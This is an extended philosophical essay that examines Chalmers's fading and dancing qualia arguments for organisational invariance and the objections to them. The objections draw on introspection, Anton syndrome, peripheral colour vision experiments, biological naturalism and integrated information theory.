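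The charge of confusion seems too strong. Chalmers's principle, that a person can notice when their experiences change significantly, is explicitly about a change of experience. If Dave is still the same person after the surgeon switches a tenth of his brain, which most people would accept, the principle applies to him. But van Heuveln and colleagues do give a reason to doubt the principle. Normally we notice a change because our memory of the earlier colour stays the same while the present colour changes. If the switch changes both, it is no longer surprising that Dave notices nothing. His mistake is about how the apple looked a second ago, whereas Joe was mistaken about what he was experiencing at that moment.

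We can change the case so that it doesn't depend on memory. The right side of the brain handles the left half of what we see, and vice versa. Suppose the surgeon switches only the colour circuit on the right side while Dave looks at a large red wall. If each half of his visual experience depends on its own circuit, the left half of the wall now looks blue and the right half still looks red. Yet Dave says that the wall is the same colour all over. He doesn't need memory to notice the difference, since he experiences both colours at once, so van Heuveln and colleagues' explanation doesn't apply. A holist could deny that the two halves would differ in colour. Without holism, though, an error by Dave about the wall is about as hard to believe as an error by Joe about the uniforms.

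Memory also matters less if the switch removes a feature of experience. Suppose Dave has a headache that stops hurting whenever the silicon circuit is connected, but he goes on saying that it hurts. Even if he can't remember how it felt a second earlier, he is wrong about how it feels now. The argument is therefore stronger against the possibility that an upload's pain wouldn't hurt than against the possibility that the upload would see blue instead of red.

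### Whether the set-up guarantees the result

Dave must say that nothing has changed, because Chalmers has stipulated that the two circuits have the same effects. Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, calls this argument by assumption. He thinks feeling might be a physical property that a computer model lacks, just as a model of the planets lacks their movement, except that only the one who feels can observe it. If so, flipping between a feeling system and a computational copy could turn feeling on and off. Both would say "I am feeling", but only the feeling system would be right. Nobody outside could tell, and the system could not report the difference, because Chalmers has ruled out any difference in what it does.

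Harnad objects to a passage in which Chalmers says that if noticing were not functional, it would be "a thin event indeed", since it could not affect anything the system did. Harnad answers that the difference between feeling and not feeling could be enormous for the one who feels, whatever its effects. He adds that noticing itself feels like something, so we can't assume it is only a functional process. He claims only that Chalmers has not ruled out a copy without feeling, not that such a copy is possible.

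Harnad is right that Dave's reports are worthless as evidence. Chalmers suggests that a surgeon might one day perform the experiment, and that when Dave reports a constant shade of red, "the evidence will be hard to seriously dispute". But people who think that Dave's qualia would dance predict the same report, so it should not change anyone's mind.

Chalmers infers that Dave's experience stays the same from the principle that a rational, attentive person can notice large changes in experience, not from Dave's saying so. Someone could accept that principle without having decided whether silicon matters, so the argument as a whole isn't circular. Its weak point is our evidence for the principle. In ordinary life, when a colour we are looking at changes, our brain's functional state changes too. We have never observed an experience changing while the brain's functional state stayed the same,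 so we can't infer from our everyday success in noticing changes whether we would notice one of that kind.

Harnad's example also differs from Chalmers's in that a flip that turned off all feeling would leave no conscious being to overlook the loss. Chalmers's Dave is conscious throughout, because the surgeon switches only a small part of his brain.

Other critics deny that Dave would have to stay silent. Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, supposes that chance plays a part in how brains work. The neural circuit and its copy might then drift into different states, even though they follow the same rules. Switching between them could produce a sequence of outputs that neither would produce alone, as a film might flicker if its frames alternated between two slightly different films. Dave might notice the flicker, but he might also notice one if the backup were made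 of neurons, so his noticing would not show that silicon had changed his qualia. The surgeon could avoid the problem by matching the states of the two circuits just before each flip.

Chalmers also considers a rewiring that might seem to make qualia dance. A surgeon swaps the red and blue inputs to a central part of the brain, then alters all the connections leading out of it so that the rest of the brain responds as before. If she did this repeatedly, the person's colour experiences would probably alternate while his behaviour stayed the same. Chalmers replies that the central area's outputs include retrieved memories and instructions for movement, so she could not compensate just by swapping "red" outputs for "blue" ones. She would probably have to simulate what the area would have done with the original input, and the simulation would then be performing the area's function. In any case,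 the rewiring preserves behaviour but not functional organisation, so it would not be a counterexample to organisational invariance.

### Which of Chalmers's arguments is stronger

In 1995 and 1996, Chalmers thought the dancing qualia argument was stronger than the argument from gradual replacement, even as an argument against absent qualia. An opponent might accept that Joe's experience had faded without his noticing, but Chalmers found it far harder to accept that Dave could miss something as sudden and striking as a colour changing before his eyes. Mogensen reports that by 2010 Chalmers preferred the argument from gradual replacement, though he does not say why.

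The role of memory is a good reason, whether or not it was Chalmers's. The suddenness of the switch makes Dave's failure to notice it seem incredible only if he still remembers the earlier colour accurately enough to compare it with the new one. Joe's mistake doesn't depend on memory or on whether he is the same person as someone who existed a moment earlier.

The switch doesn't help Chalmers answer Mogensen's reply to the gradual argument either. Mogensen denies that anyone in the series has a dull experience, so there is no dull experience to alternate with Dave's. Switching a tenth of the brain might take the patient from definitely having a vivid experience to a state where it is indeterminate whether he has it. If the range of borderline cases were narrower than a tenth of the brain, the switch could take him from vivid experience to none, but then nobody would be left to be mistaken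 about it.

The argument from gradual replacement gives us a reason to expect that a silicon copy of Dave would have experiences as rich as his, but only the argument from switching gives us a reason to expect that red would look the same to it. If the switching argument is the weaker of the two, the case for organisational invariance is weaker for the specific character of experiences than for their richness.

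## Whether introspection would detect a lost or altered quality

In Chalmers's thought experiments, Joe says he sees a bright red uniform when his experience is of pale pink, and Dave does not notice when his experience of an apple changes to one of blue. Chalmers rejects both cases because he thinks a rational, attentive person whose mind is working normally could not be so badly wrong about their own experience. If this premise is false, a silicon brain could lose a quale, or have a different one, and sincerely deny that anything had changed.

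### What the premise claims

According to Chalmers, we observe in every familiar case that "conscious beings are generally capable of forming accurate judgments about their experience", unless they are distracted or irrational. This premise allows for slight mistakes. It covers only conscious beings who have the concepts for judging their own experience, so neither Robot nor a baby is an exception.

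Since Joe's mistake involves no contradiction, the premise can only be a contingent fact about our world. We normally need evidence to establish such facts, and it would be strange to discover one just by reflecting on how absurd Joe seems, a point that Block (2023) attributes to Adam Pautz in *The Border between Seeing and Thinking*. Chalmers does appeal to evidence, but all of it comes from brains made entirely of living tissue.

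### Why a doubter should not trust Joe

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, considers whom the argument is meant to persuade. Its audience is people who suspect that silicon cannot support experience. He argues that they have no reason to accept the premise in Joe's case:

1. Robot says that it has vivid experiences, but these people doubt that it has any. So they do not trust Robot's reports.
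2. A patient with one neuron left gives the same reports and is almost physically identical to Robot. They should not trust that patient either.
3. Further back in the series are two patients who differ only slightly. The doubters are confident that one of them is unconscious if Robot is, but they are unsure about the other. If they distrust one patient's reports, it is unclear why they should rely on the other's.
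4. They could extend their trust in Dave forwards along the series, or their distrust of Robot backwards, and the thought experiment does not favour either.
5. So they have no reason to assume that Joe is right about his own experience.

Chalmers could not answer this objection by claiming that introspection is never wrong, because the doubters would reply that Joe may not be introspecting at all, only producing the words that introspection would have produced.

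Chalmers has a better answer to the charge of inconsistency. His premise is about conscious beings, and it doesn't require anyone to take Joe's word for anything. In the fading case Joe is conscious and Robot is not, so someone can distrust Robot and still expect Joe to be roughly right. This shows that the two attitudes are compatible, but not that the premise is true of Joe, and Schwitzgebel can explain why it might not be.

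Suppose that the brain has an introspection module, which monitors other parts of the brain. When Dave looks at a red uniform, the module receives a signal *s* from his visual cortex and produces a report *R* = *g*(*s*), such as "I see vivid red". The surgeon replaces the visual cortex with chips that send exactly the same *s*. The module must then produce the same *R*, whether or not he still experiences red. So if Joe's experience has faded, we should expect him to be wrong about it even though his module works perfectly.

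Schwitzgebel compares failing to notice a lost or altered quality to misjudging the colour of a tree. Suppose you are looking at a green tree 50 feet away in good light. If someone replaced it with a red tree and put a device in front of it that turned the red light green, you would still say the tree was green. Your mistake would not be surprising or show that your eyesight was normally unreliable.

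Schwitzgebel admits that real introspection is unlikely to be so tidy. A more realistic account would probably not help Chalmers, though, because wherever introspection takes place, the remaining neurons receive the same signals as before. If the surgeon replaced the module itself, the quale might change too, but the person would have no concept or memory suited to detecting the change. He compares this to not noticing that a shade of maroon looks slightly different after a blink. That comparison is less convincing, as he partly concedes, because we have separate concepts for red and blue and usually remember easily which we have just seen.

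Schwitzgebel accepts something close to Chalmers's conclusion for a different reason. He thinks that if the universe contains many kinds of intelligent aliens, humans are unlikely to be among a lucky few made of the right material for consciousness.

### What counts as a malfunction

Chalmers says that Joe suffers from no "functional pathology". Block points out that this could mean two things. It could mean that Joe's internal states cause one another in the usual pattern, which is true by stipulation. It could also mean that those states perform their normal functions. One normal function of an experience of pink is to help the person judge that they are seeing pink. Joe's experience of pink leads him to judge that he is seeing bright red, so in this sense his introspection is not working. Block sees no neutral reason to consider only the causal pattern. Someone who thinks that the pattern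 determines experience might do so, but that is what the argument is supposed to establish.

Chalmers could instead list the conditions that make introspection unreliable, such as distraction and self-deception, and say that Joe has none of them. Block replies that Joe's own condition may belong on the list, and that we cannot leave it off just because nobody in ordinary life has it. To find out what belongs there, we would have to study how experiences produce judgements. Block also thinks that a person's reasoning could be in good order while cut off from their experience, because perception and thought are different kinds of process.

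Block imagines texting himself "Just ran out of milk" to show how little we can infer from familiar cases. The text is good evidence that he used to have milk. But if the world had come into existence a moment ago with the text already in it, the text and all other evidence of the past would be misleading. We know of no precedent for error on that scale, but that does not make it impossible.

Chalmers uses the same comparison for the opposite purpose, saying we should take dancing qualia no more seriously than the idea that the world is five minutes old. But almost nobody has a reason to believe the world is that young, whereas evidence for a biological theory of consciousness would give someone a reason to expect Joe's mistake. Whether the mistake seems fantastic therefore depends on how good that evidence is.

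### Repairing the premise

Mogensen finds Block's complaint understandable but would not be surprised if someone found a way around it, since something bizarre is clearly going on in Joe's case. One option is to define malfunction as poor reasoning. Joe's beliefs fit together, he draws sensible inferences, and he does not make up stories to cover gaps. Both sides can agree on this without assuming that organisation determines experience. The premise would then be that people who reason well are not badly wrong about their experience. This is clearer, but Block would still deny that good reasoning guarantees good introspection.

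Another defence is that rejecting the premise might undermine our knowledge of our own experience. If Joe can be this wrong while everything seems normal to him, perhaps we are too. One reply, suggested by the tree example, is that a method can give us knowledge in ordinary conditions even if it would fail in strange ones. Macpherson (*A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection*, 2010) finds this kind of reply unsatisfying for our own minds, because we seem to know that we have experiences without first knowing that conditions are normal. She proposes that introspecting a real experience is a different kind of state from falsely judging that one has such an experience. On her view, Dave can know what he is experiencing even though someone else could make the same judgement falsely.

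Chalmers's later idea that experiences are part of our beliefs about them does not support the premise either. If Joe looks at a uniform and thinks "it's like this", his faded experience is part of the thought, and the thought is true. He is wrong only when he classes the experience as vivid. This makes him less out of touch with his experience than Chalmers originally suggested, and so a little more plausible.

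The remaining argument appeals to simplicity. Schwitzgebel agrees that it would be more elegant if Dave, Joe and Robot were all conscious and all reported their experience accurately. That should carry some weight with someone who has no view about silicon, but much less with someone who already has evidence that the material matters.

### The chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed replacing parts of real brains to test whether a material can support consciousness. Surgeons would replace a small area of a volunteer's brain with a chip and ask her whether any experience was missing, then repeat this in other areas. If she said that her vision had gone, the chip would seem unable to support visual experience, but if she noticed nothing missing, that would seem to be evidence that it could.

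David Udell and Schwitzgebel criticised this test in 2021, and Schwitzgebel draws on their criticism in his objection to Chalmers. If the chip sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals the neurons would have sent, the volunteer will say that nothing is missing, whatever she experiences. Restoring her neurons and then asking what it had been like would not help, because the same signals would have left her with the same memories.

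We could learn more from a chip that was not a perfect match. If engineers designed one to distinguish colours without copying the signals that lead people to say how colours look to them, the design would not settle the volunteer's answer in advance. The invented percentages below show how this affects the evidence.

| Chip | What the volunteer says | Chance if her colour experience remains | Chance if it has gone |
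|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | Nothing is missing | 100% | 100% |
| Imperfect match | Nothing is missing | 90% | 60% |
| Imperfect match | Colour is missing | 10% | 40% |

If we start by treating the two possibilities as equally likely, her report with the perfect chip doesn't change the probabilities. With the imperfect chip, if she says nothing is missing, the probability that she still experiences colour rises from 50% to 60%, and if she says colour is missing, it falls to 20%. In practice we would not know the right percentages. People who think that only the signals, and not the experience, affect what she says could reasonably choose different ones from people who think that a normal report is hard to produce without experience.

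If the volunteer could sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones but said that they had no colour, we would still have some reason to believe her, as we do with blindsight patients, who respond to things they say they cannot see. But we could not conclude that the silicon itself caused the loss. She can only say something different if some signal in her brain is different, so the chip must have changed her functional organisation as well as her brain's material. Another silicon chip with better connections might restore her experience of colour.

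The test could therefore help surgeons reject a bad implant, but it could not show that two perfectly matched parts differ in the experience they support.

### Blind people who say they can see

People with Anton syndrome are blind but deny it. The usual cause is damage to the visual cortex on both sides of the brain, often from strokes. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects but denied she had lost her sight and gave invented accounts of her surroundings.

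Macpherson discusses a patient known as H.S., whom Georg Goldenberg and colleagues described in 1995. When her doctor hid his face behind a black fan, H.S. said she could see it and that he was rather tanned. When he opened and shut a pair of scissors, she guessed what they were, apparently from the sound. After he silently put them under the table, she described the handles and the cutting part and said she was seeing them.

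The most common explanation is that patients like H.S. have visual images and mistake them for sight. They would then be wrong about seeing the world but right that they were having a visual experience. Macpherson prefers the explanation that they have no visual experience and unintentionally make up what they say. They would be mistaken in the way that Joe is only if that explanation is correct.

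She supports her explanation by comparing them with blind people who have vivid visual hallucinations (Charles Bonnet syndrome). In one study, 49 of these patients (82%) said they always knew immediately that what they saw was not real. So visual images alone do not make a blind person believe that they can see. H.S.'s descriptions also changed with sounds, hints and leading questions. If H.S. was describing real experiences, objects must have kept appearing as people mentioned them, and she would probably have found that disturbing.

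Macpherson does not consider this evidence conclusive. The brain damage that stops patients from recognising their blindness might also stop them from recognising that they are having mental images rather than seeing. H.S. also said that her visual sensations were unlike normal vision, which fits the imagery explanation at least as well as it fits hers.

Whichever explanation is correct, these patients' minds are not working normally. *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia*, a case report, notes that most people with this kind of blindness do not deny it, so damage to the visual cortex cannot be the whole cause. Nobody knows what the rest is. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* suggests that it is often an injury that disconnects brain areas, while *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton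 Syndrome* mentions memory loss or confusion as a possible explanation. The patients also cannot do what sighted people do, whereas Joe could describe a stranger's face from across the room.

Chalmers can therefore fairly say that the syndrome is outside the scope of his premise. Mogensen thinks Chalmers still has to explain why unnoticed blindness in Joe would be much harder to accept than unnoticed blindness in a real patient. Chalmers might reply that many blind patients realise they are blind. But those patients have lost both the experience and the signals from their visual cortex, and they may be noticing only the loss of the signals, which Joe's chips would keep sending.

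Block draws on a related condition in which people who are paralysed on one side deny the paralysis. Asked to raise the paralysed arm, they say that they are doing so, although they can see that it is not moving. They may therefore be having one experience and reporting another. However, in the videos Block has watched, nobody asked the patients about their experience, only about their arm. Like H.S., they are also not isomorphs, since they fall over when they try to walk.

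### Colour missing from the edges of vision

People without brain damage can also miss large losses of colour. In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) gave 160 people virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes. The participants looked around five 20-second scenes, such as a symphony rehearsal or a street performance, with no task. The last scene was fully in colour for the first 7 seconds. Over the next 5 seconds, the scene faded to grey except in a circle that stayed centred on wherever the person was looking, and the colour did not return in the remaining 8. The circle's size differed between four groups of 40 people.

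| Radius of the coloured circle | People who did not notice |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

A circle with a radius of 10° covers less than 5% of what we can normally see. When the researchers showed the participants afterwards what had happened, they all saw that the edges were grey, so their eyes could detect the change.

Cohen and colleagues then told 20 other people to spread their attention widely and press a button when they noticed colour disappearing. These participants still could not reliably detect the loss when it was confined to the area beyond about 37.5° from the centre of their gaze, in a headset that displayed the scene out to 45°.

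None of these people was necessarily wrong about their experience. Their visual systems may have filled in the missing colour, in which case they were wrong about the display but right about how it looked. Alternatively, the edges may have looked grey to them without their noticing, or they may never have had much colour experience there and only believed that they did.

Researchers disagree about how much of the apparent richness of peripheral vision is a mistaken belief. Beatson, Metzger and Toscani (2026), in *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, discuss a study in which people misjudged the tilt of a pattern in their peripheral vision and were more confident in their wrong answers when other patterns surrounded it. Beatson and colleagues object that the study did not test central vision for comparison, so it cannot show that people are especially overconfident about peripheral vision.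 They think the brain may also extend what we see in the centre outwards and fill in details from what it has learned about the world. Haun (2021), in *What is visible across the visual field?*, modelled human sensitivity to colour and found no large difference in kind between the colourfulness of natural scenes in central and peripheral vision. If so, people may be right that their peripheral vision is normally colourful.

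Memory might also affect whether people notice missing colour. In *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision* (Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues, 2026), 12 people studied scenes in virtual reality and later turned their heads towards a view that was grey outside a small central area. Two of the six who had just seen a neighbouring part of the scene noticed the missing colour, compared with none of the six who had seen a plain grey image. If two of the twelve were going to notice anyway, both would be in the first group by chance about 23% of the time.

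The participants in all these experiments presumably had normally working brains, so they are better evidence about ordinary introspection than patients with Anton syndrome. They are still not much like Joe. Most of those who missed the change were not attending to the edges, and Chalmers's premise allows for inattention. The results from people who were told to look for missing colour are harder to reconcile with his premise, although these people overlooked the loss only far from the centre of their gaze.

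The light reaching the participants' eyes also changed, so their brains received a signal they could have used to detect it. Those who at first missed the change saw it as soon as someone pointed it out. Telling Joe that his experience had faded would not help him notice, because his chips send the same signals whether or not it has faded.

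## Theories on which physical makeup shapes experience

We cannot tell from a person's reports whether a perfectly matched chip preserves their experience, so we need a theory of what experience depends on. Several philosophers and neuroscientists think it depends on the brain's physical makeup as well as, or instead of, the computations the brain carries out. They disagree about which physical features matter, and only some of their theories contradict organisational invariance.

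### Block on mechanisms

In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2025), Ned Block argues that computational functionalists have neglected the possibility that consciousness requires particular biological mechanisms underneath the brain's computations. If it does, a machine could carry out the same computations by other means and feel nothing. According to *Does consciousness require biology?*, SelfAwarePatterns' summary of the paper, one possibility he discusses is that the chemical side of the brain's electrochemical signalling matters. One objection is that these mechanisms are just more computations at a lower level. Block answers that at some lower level there will be something that is not a computation, unless the universe is ultimately made of information.

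In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block says that the mechanism matters for experience, rather than the material itself. He says that neurons made of other chemicals, with different ions (electrically charged atoms), might still work by a similar mechanism. If burglar alarms had experiences, then on Block's view replacing copper relays with silver ones would not change those experiences, because both work by the same mechanism. Replacing the relays with water valves might change them, even though the alarm would still follow the same rules.

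Block's main comparison is between adding, which a computer can actually do, and freezing, which it can simulate without anything in it turning to crystal. He thinks there is a good case that reasoning is like adding, but he says we don't know whether consciousness is like adding or like freezing.

Block acknowledges that he has little evidence for a biological requirement. He told Carroll only that he considers it about as plausible as computational functionalism. His paper's argument is partly about how we could know that anything else is conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel's *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* reports him as holding that similarity to humans, at the right grain of functional or biological description, is our only sufficient ground for attributing consciousness to nonhumans. In humans the computations and the mechanisms always occur together,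 so we cannot tell from our own case whether it matters more that a chatbot converses like us or that a jellyfish has neurons like us. This is a good reason not to assume that the right computations are enough, but it is no reason to think that a silicon copy would feel nothing.

### Living things and computers

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He argues that conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. He emphasises features such as autopoiesis, the process by which an organism keeps producing its own parts. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. If so, a machine could have them without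 being alive, and the dispute would be about those properties rather than life.

Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, asks biological naturalists whether computers could match what conscious animals do. Some think they couldn't, perhaps because an essential ability requires a metabolism. Others think a computer could match an animal's abilities and still lack consciousness because it is made of the wrong material. He reads Peter Godfrey-Smith as doubting that computers could match the abilities and Searle as denying that matching them would be enough for consciousness, while Block explores both ideas.

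Phenomenal character can vary while function stays fixed only if matching a mind's abilities is not enough to match its experience. But Schwitzgebel describes function in broad terms, such as observable behaviour and having a long-term memory. In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) ask a different question, whether biology allows brains to process information in ways that nothing else can. We need both questions to work out which views contradict organisational invariance.

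| What someone might hold | Could a computer behave like a frog? | Could chips do everything neurons do? | Organisational invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frog's abilities require a metabolism | No | No | Could still be true |
| Consciousness requires detailed processing that only neurons can do, though frog-like behaviour does not | Yes | No | Could still be true |
| Consciousness requires the chemistry of neurons, even if chips could do all the same processing | Yes | Yes | False |

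Klatzmann and Doerig argue that nobody could test the view in the last row, for the same reason that Schneider's chip test fails when the chip is a perfect match. They admit the view could be true but call it scientifically inert.

They cite the real case of a blind patient who reported simple visual experiences when researchers stimulated the patient's visual cortex through implanted electrodes. They say that someone who thinks chemistry matters would have to doubt those reports. That seems wrong, because the electrodes stimulated living neurons, which may have all the chemistry that experience needs. Their general point is better, but it applies equally to the claim that a matched chip preserves experience.

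Views on which brains process information in a special way are easier to test, but their defenders must show both that only living systems can do this processing and that consciousness depends on it. Klatzmann and Doerig find that current proposals show at most one of these. For example, experiments have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine signals in their dendrites, the branches that receive inputs, but nobody has shown that a machine could not combine signals in that way.

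Another proposal is that brains vary continuously, whereas digital computers store numbers to a limited precision. In a chaotic system, a tiny rounding error can grow until the computer's version behaves differently from the original. Klatzmann and Doerig reply that the weather is chaotic too, yet climate models still get its long-run patterns right. An emulation's thoughts might likewise diverge from the original person's while it still thinks in that person's way. Its state would no longer correspond to the person's, but that alone would give us no reason to think it had lost the redness of red.

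### Whether anything but a neuron could do a neuron's job

Godfrey-Smith, Block and the philosopher Rosa Cao doubt that a silicon chip could take over all of a neuron's functions. Pober and Schwitzgebel find their case convincing and list some of the difficulties. The speed of a signal depends on the lengths of a neuron's branches, and small differences in timing can have large effects later. The cell's membrane contains tens of thousands of ion channels, tiny gates that respond in different ways to different chemicals. Nitric oxide passes straight through membranes and acts on structures inside other cells. Blood flow and glia also affect neurons. Many changes build up inside a cell without immediately making it fire. A replacement that reproduced all of this precisely would probably have to be another living neuron.

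If that is right, the laws of nature do not allow a silicon isomorph of a human brain. Organisational invariance would then be only trivially true of silicon, because there could be no silicon isomorphs to violate it. The principle would still cover isomorphs made of living cells. But it would not apply to a silicon upload that matched a person only roughly, so someone could accept the principle and still expect the upload to feel nothing. Chalmers's thought experiments would not rule this out, since they require chips that match neurons well enough to leave the patient's judgements unchanged.

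How closely a chip must match the neuron it replaces depends on how finely we specify the functional organisation. Chalmers asks only for enough detail to determine a person's behavioural capacities, and neurons change from day to day without altering those capacities much. If a chip differed from a neuron no more than the neuron changes from one day to the next, the person's capacities should survive the replacement. Whether a chip could match a neuron that closely is an engineering question that the list of difficulties does not settle.

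The argument is also stronger against a chip implanted in a brain than against software. The chip has to respond to real nitric oxide, and perhaps release some, because the cells around it are alive. An emulation of the whole brain would represent nitric oxide with numbers, and the difficulty would be measuring its effects and having enough computing power to calculate them. Godfrey-Smith (2023) would still object to such an emulation, because he thinks an artificial system would need different hardware even to be as good a candidate for consciousness as a fly.

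### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory (IIT), which ties experience to physical causes without requiring life. *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, distinguishes it from both computational functionalism and biological naturalism. IIT's defenders begin with features that they think every experience has, such as being unified, and ask what a physical system would need to have them. They conclude that the way the system's parts affect one another can account for every property of an experience, and that the system's effects on the outside world do not matter.

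*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) uses two main quantities. The first, φ<sub>s</sub>, measures how much a system's causal power over itself depends on its being a single whole. To find it, we divide the system in the way that least reduces this power and measure the reduction. If there is no reduction, φ<sub>s</sub> is zero and the system as a whole has no experience. Among overlapping candidate systems, only the one with the highest φ<sub>s</sub> is conscious. The second quantity, Φ, measures how rich the system's causal structure is.

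IIT's defenders point out that the theory fits some facts about the brain. The cerebellum, whose wiring divides into separate modules, does not contribute to consciousness, even though it has several times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex. In early deep sleep, when people lose consciousness, groups of neurons in the cortex stop interacting effectively.

The theory also implies that an inactive part of the brain can contribute to experience, but only if it is still able to become active. In an example with five units, one unit, E, is off. While E can still come on, all five units contribute and Φ is above 10. If E is permanently stuck off, Φ falls to 3.31, although every unit is in the same state as before. This does not conflict with organisational invariance, because a unit that can no longer come on follows a different rule.

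### A loop and a chain with the same outputs

A lamp that blinks after someone presses a button shows how two circuits can behave alike and differ in integration. One circuit is a loop of two units, X and Y. Using the same notation as for the burglar alarm, with I for the button, its rules are:

- X′ = I or Y
- Y′ = X

The lamp is on whenever Y is on. The other circuit is a chain of six units, in which C1 copies the button, C2 copies C1, and so on up to C6. Its lamp is on whenever C2, C4 or C6 is on. Everything is off at the start, and someone presses both buttons only at step 0.

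| Step | On in the loop | On in the chain | Loop's lamp | Chain's lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | C1 | Off | Off |
| 2 | Y | C2 | On | On |
| 3 | X | C3 | Off | Off |
| 4 | Y | C4 | On | On |
| 5 | X | C5 | Off | Off |
| 6 | Y | C6 | On | On |
| 7 | X | None | Off | Off |
| 8 | Y | None | On | Off |

The lamps agree up to step 7, whatever the pattern of button presses. To make them agree up to step 101, we would need a chain of 100 units. Replacing feedback with a longer one-way circuit this way is called unfolding.

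We can compare their integration by dividing each circuit into two groups and cutting the wires that run in one direction between them. In the chain, one group can be C1 alone. No wire runs back to C1, so a cut in that direction removes nothing, and φ<sub>s</sub> is zero. In the loop, each unit copies the other while the button is off, so a cut in either direction removes a wire that affects a unit's state. *IIT 4.0* gives a similar ring of six slightly unreliable copying units a φ<sub>s</sub> of 1.74. According to IIT, the loop could therefore have a very simple experience, but the chain as a whole could not.

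The two circuits are not functionally isomorphic at the level of their units. The loop has two units and the chain has six. If someone switches on Y by hand, X comes on next and then Y again, whereas switching on C4 never affects C2. Organisational invariance therefore does not require them to have the same experience, and they are a counterexample only to the cruder claim that the same inputs and outputs guarantee the same experience.

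*IIT 4.0* gives an example in which the systems match more closely. Three devices each count eight coins and then open a gate. Each has three units and goes through eight overall states in the same order. Yet Φ is 21.01 for one and 3.64 for another, and the third splits into two smaller systems. Block's little men track only one state for the whole system, so they could use the same table for all three devices. But the units affect one another differently in each device, so the devices are not isomorphs in Chalmers's sense either.

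### The unfolding argument

Adrien Doerig and colleagues used unfolding to criticise IIT in *The Unfolding Argument* (2019):

1. Experiments on consciousness rely on what subjects report or do.
2. For any system with feedback, there could be a one-way system that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. The two systems would give the same results in every experiment.
4. According to IIT, only the system with feedback could be conscious.
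5. So no experiment could show that IIT is right about the two systems.

They conclude that IIT is either false or beyond the reach of science. IIT's defenders accept that a one-way system could behave as we do, but they reject this conclusion. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that consciousness depends on what a system is rather than what it does, so behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is conscious. This position is consistent, but it leaves open how we could find out whether IIT is true.

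A better reply is that we can test the theory on humans and then extend it. Nobody has an unfolded brain, so we can compare people's reports with the feedback in their brains, for example during waking and deep sleep. If integration predicted experience better than anything else, we would have some reason to rely on the theory in unfamiliar cases. The evidence would be indirect, and another theory might fit the human data equally well but give a different answer about one-way systems.

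The unfolding argument is also a problem for other theories besides IIT. The loop and the chain process information differently, so anyone who thinks internal processing matters, not just inputs and outputs, could say one is conscious and the other is not. Comparing the two lamps would not test that claim either. If functionalists may use evidence from humans to decide which internal processes matter, defenders of IIT may do the same. The argument does show that the unfolded case doesn't support IIT, since the only reason to think the one-way system lacks experience comes from IIT.

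### Computers that simulate brains

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) apply IIT to computers in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*. They compare small systems with a basic stored-program computer that simulates them, and find that the two can be functionally equivalent without having the same experience, whatever the simulated system does. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes one such pair. A system of four logic gates forms a single integrated whole, and a computer of 117 gates reproduces everything it does. But φ is zero for the computer as a whole, which breaks up into small parts. The causal structures of these parts are trivial and would be the same if the computer were simulating something else.

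Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without replicating our experience. Tononi and Christof Koch, in *Consciousness* (2014), compare this with a simulation of a giant star, which does not bend space-time around the computer running it. They expect an ordinary computer to break up into many small systems because each of its components connects to only a few others.

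A computer and the system it simulates, unlike the loop and the chain, may be isomorphs by Chalmers's test. We could match each of the system's four gates to a location in the computer's memory. From any starting state, the contents of those locations would change after every cycle of the program exactly as the states of the gates would. Under this matching, the computer has the same organisation as the gates. If IIT is right, it doesn't have their experience, so organisational invariance is false.

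A defender of IIT can object that the memory locations do not affect one another directly, and critics can make the same objection to the written records in Chalmers's version. Neurons also act on one another indirectly, for example through the chemicals that cross a synapse. But each synapse has its own chemicals, while one set of central circuits reads and rewrites all the memory locations. The disagreement about uploads therefore depends on whether a causal connection through shared circuits counts as the same kind of connection as the one between neurons.

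IIT does not require a conscious system to be biological. *What we are is more than what we do* allows that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. According to the theory, replacing each neuron with a separate chip might preserve a brain's experience, but simulating the brain on an ordinary computer would not. But the theory also determines how to divide a system into units, and if the chips' internal parts turned out to be the relevant units, even replacing neurons with chips could change the experience.

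Murray Shanahan's *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses versions of gradual neuron replacement to criticise IIT's rejection of functionalism. Michael Cerullo has also used neuron replacement against the theory. One way to develop the objection is to start with a patient whose neurons have been replaced by separate chips and who, according to IIT, may still be fully conscious. Engineers then merge the chips' tasks, as Chalmers merged those of his tiny people, until a single computer does everything. The patient's behaviour never changes, but IIT implies that by the end he has lost his experience. If it faded gradually, he was at some point like Joe, the subject of Chalmers's fading qualia argument, whose experience fades while his behaviour stays the same.

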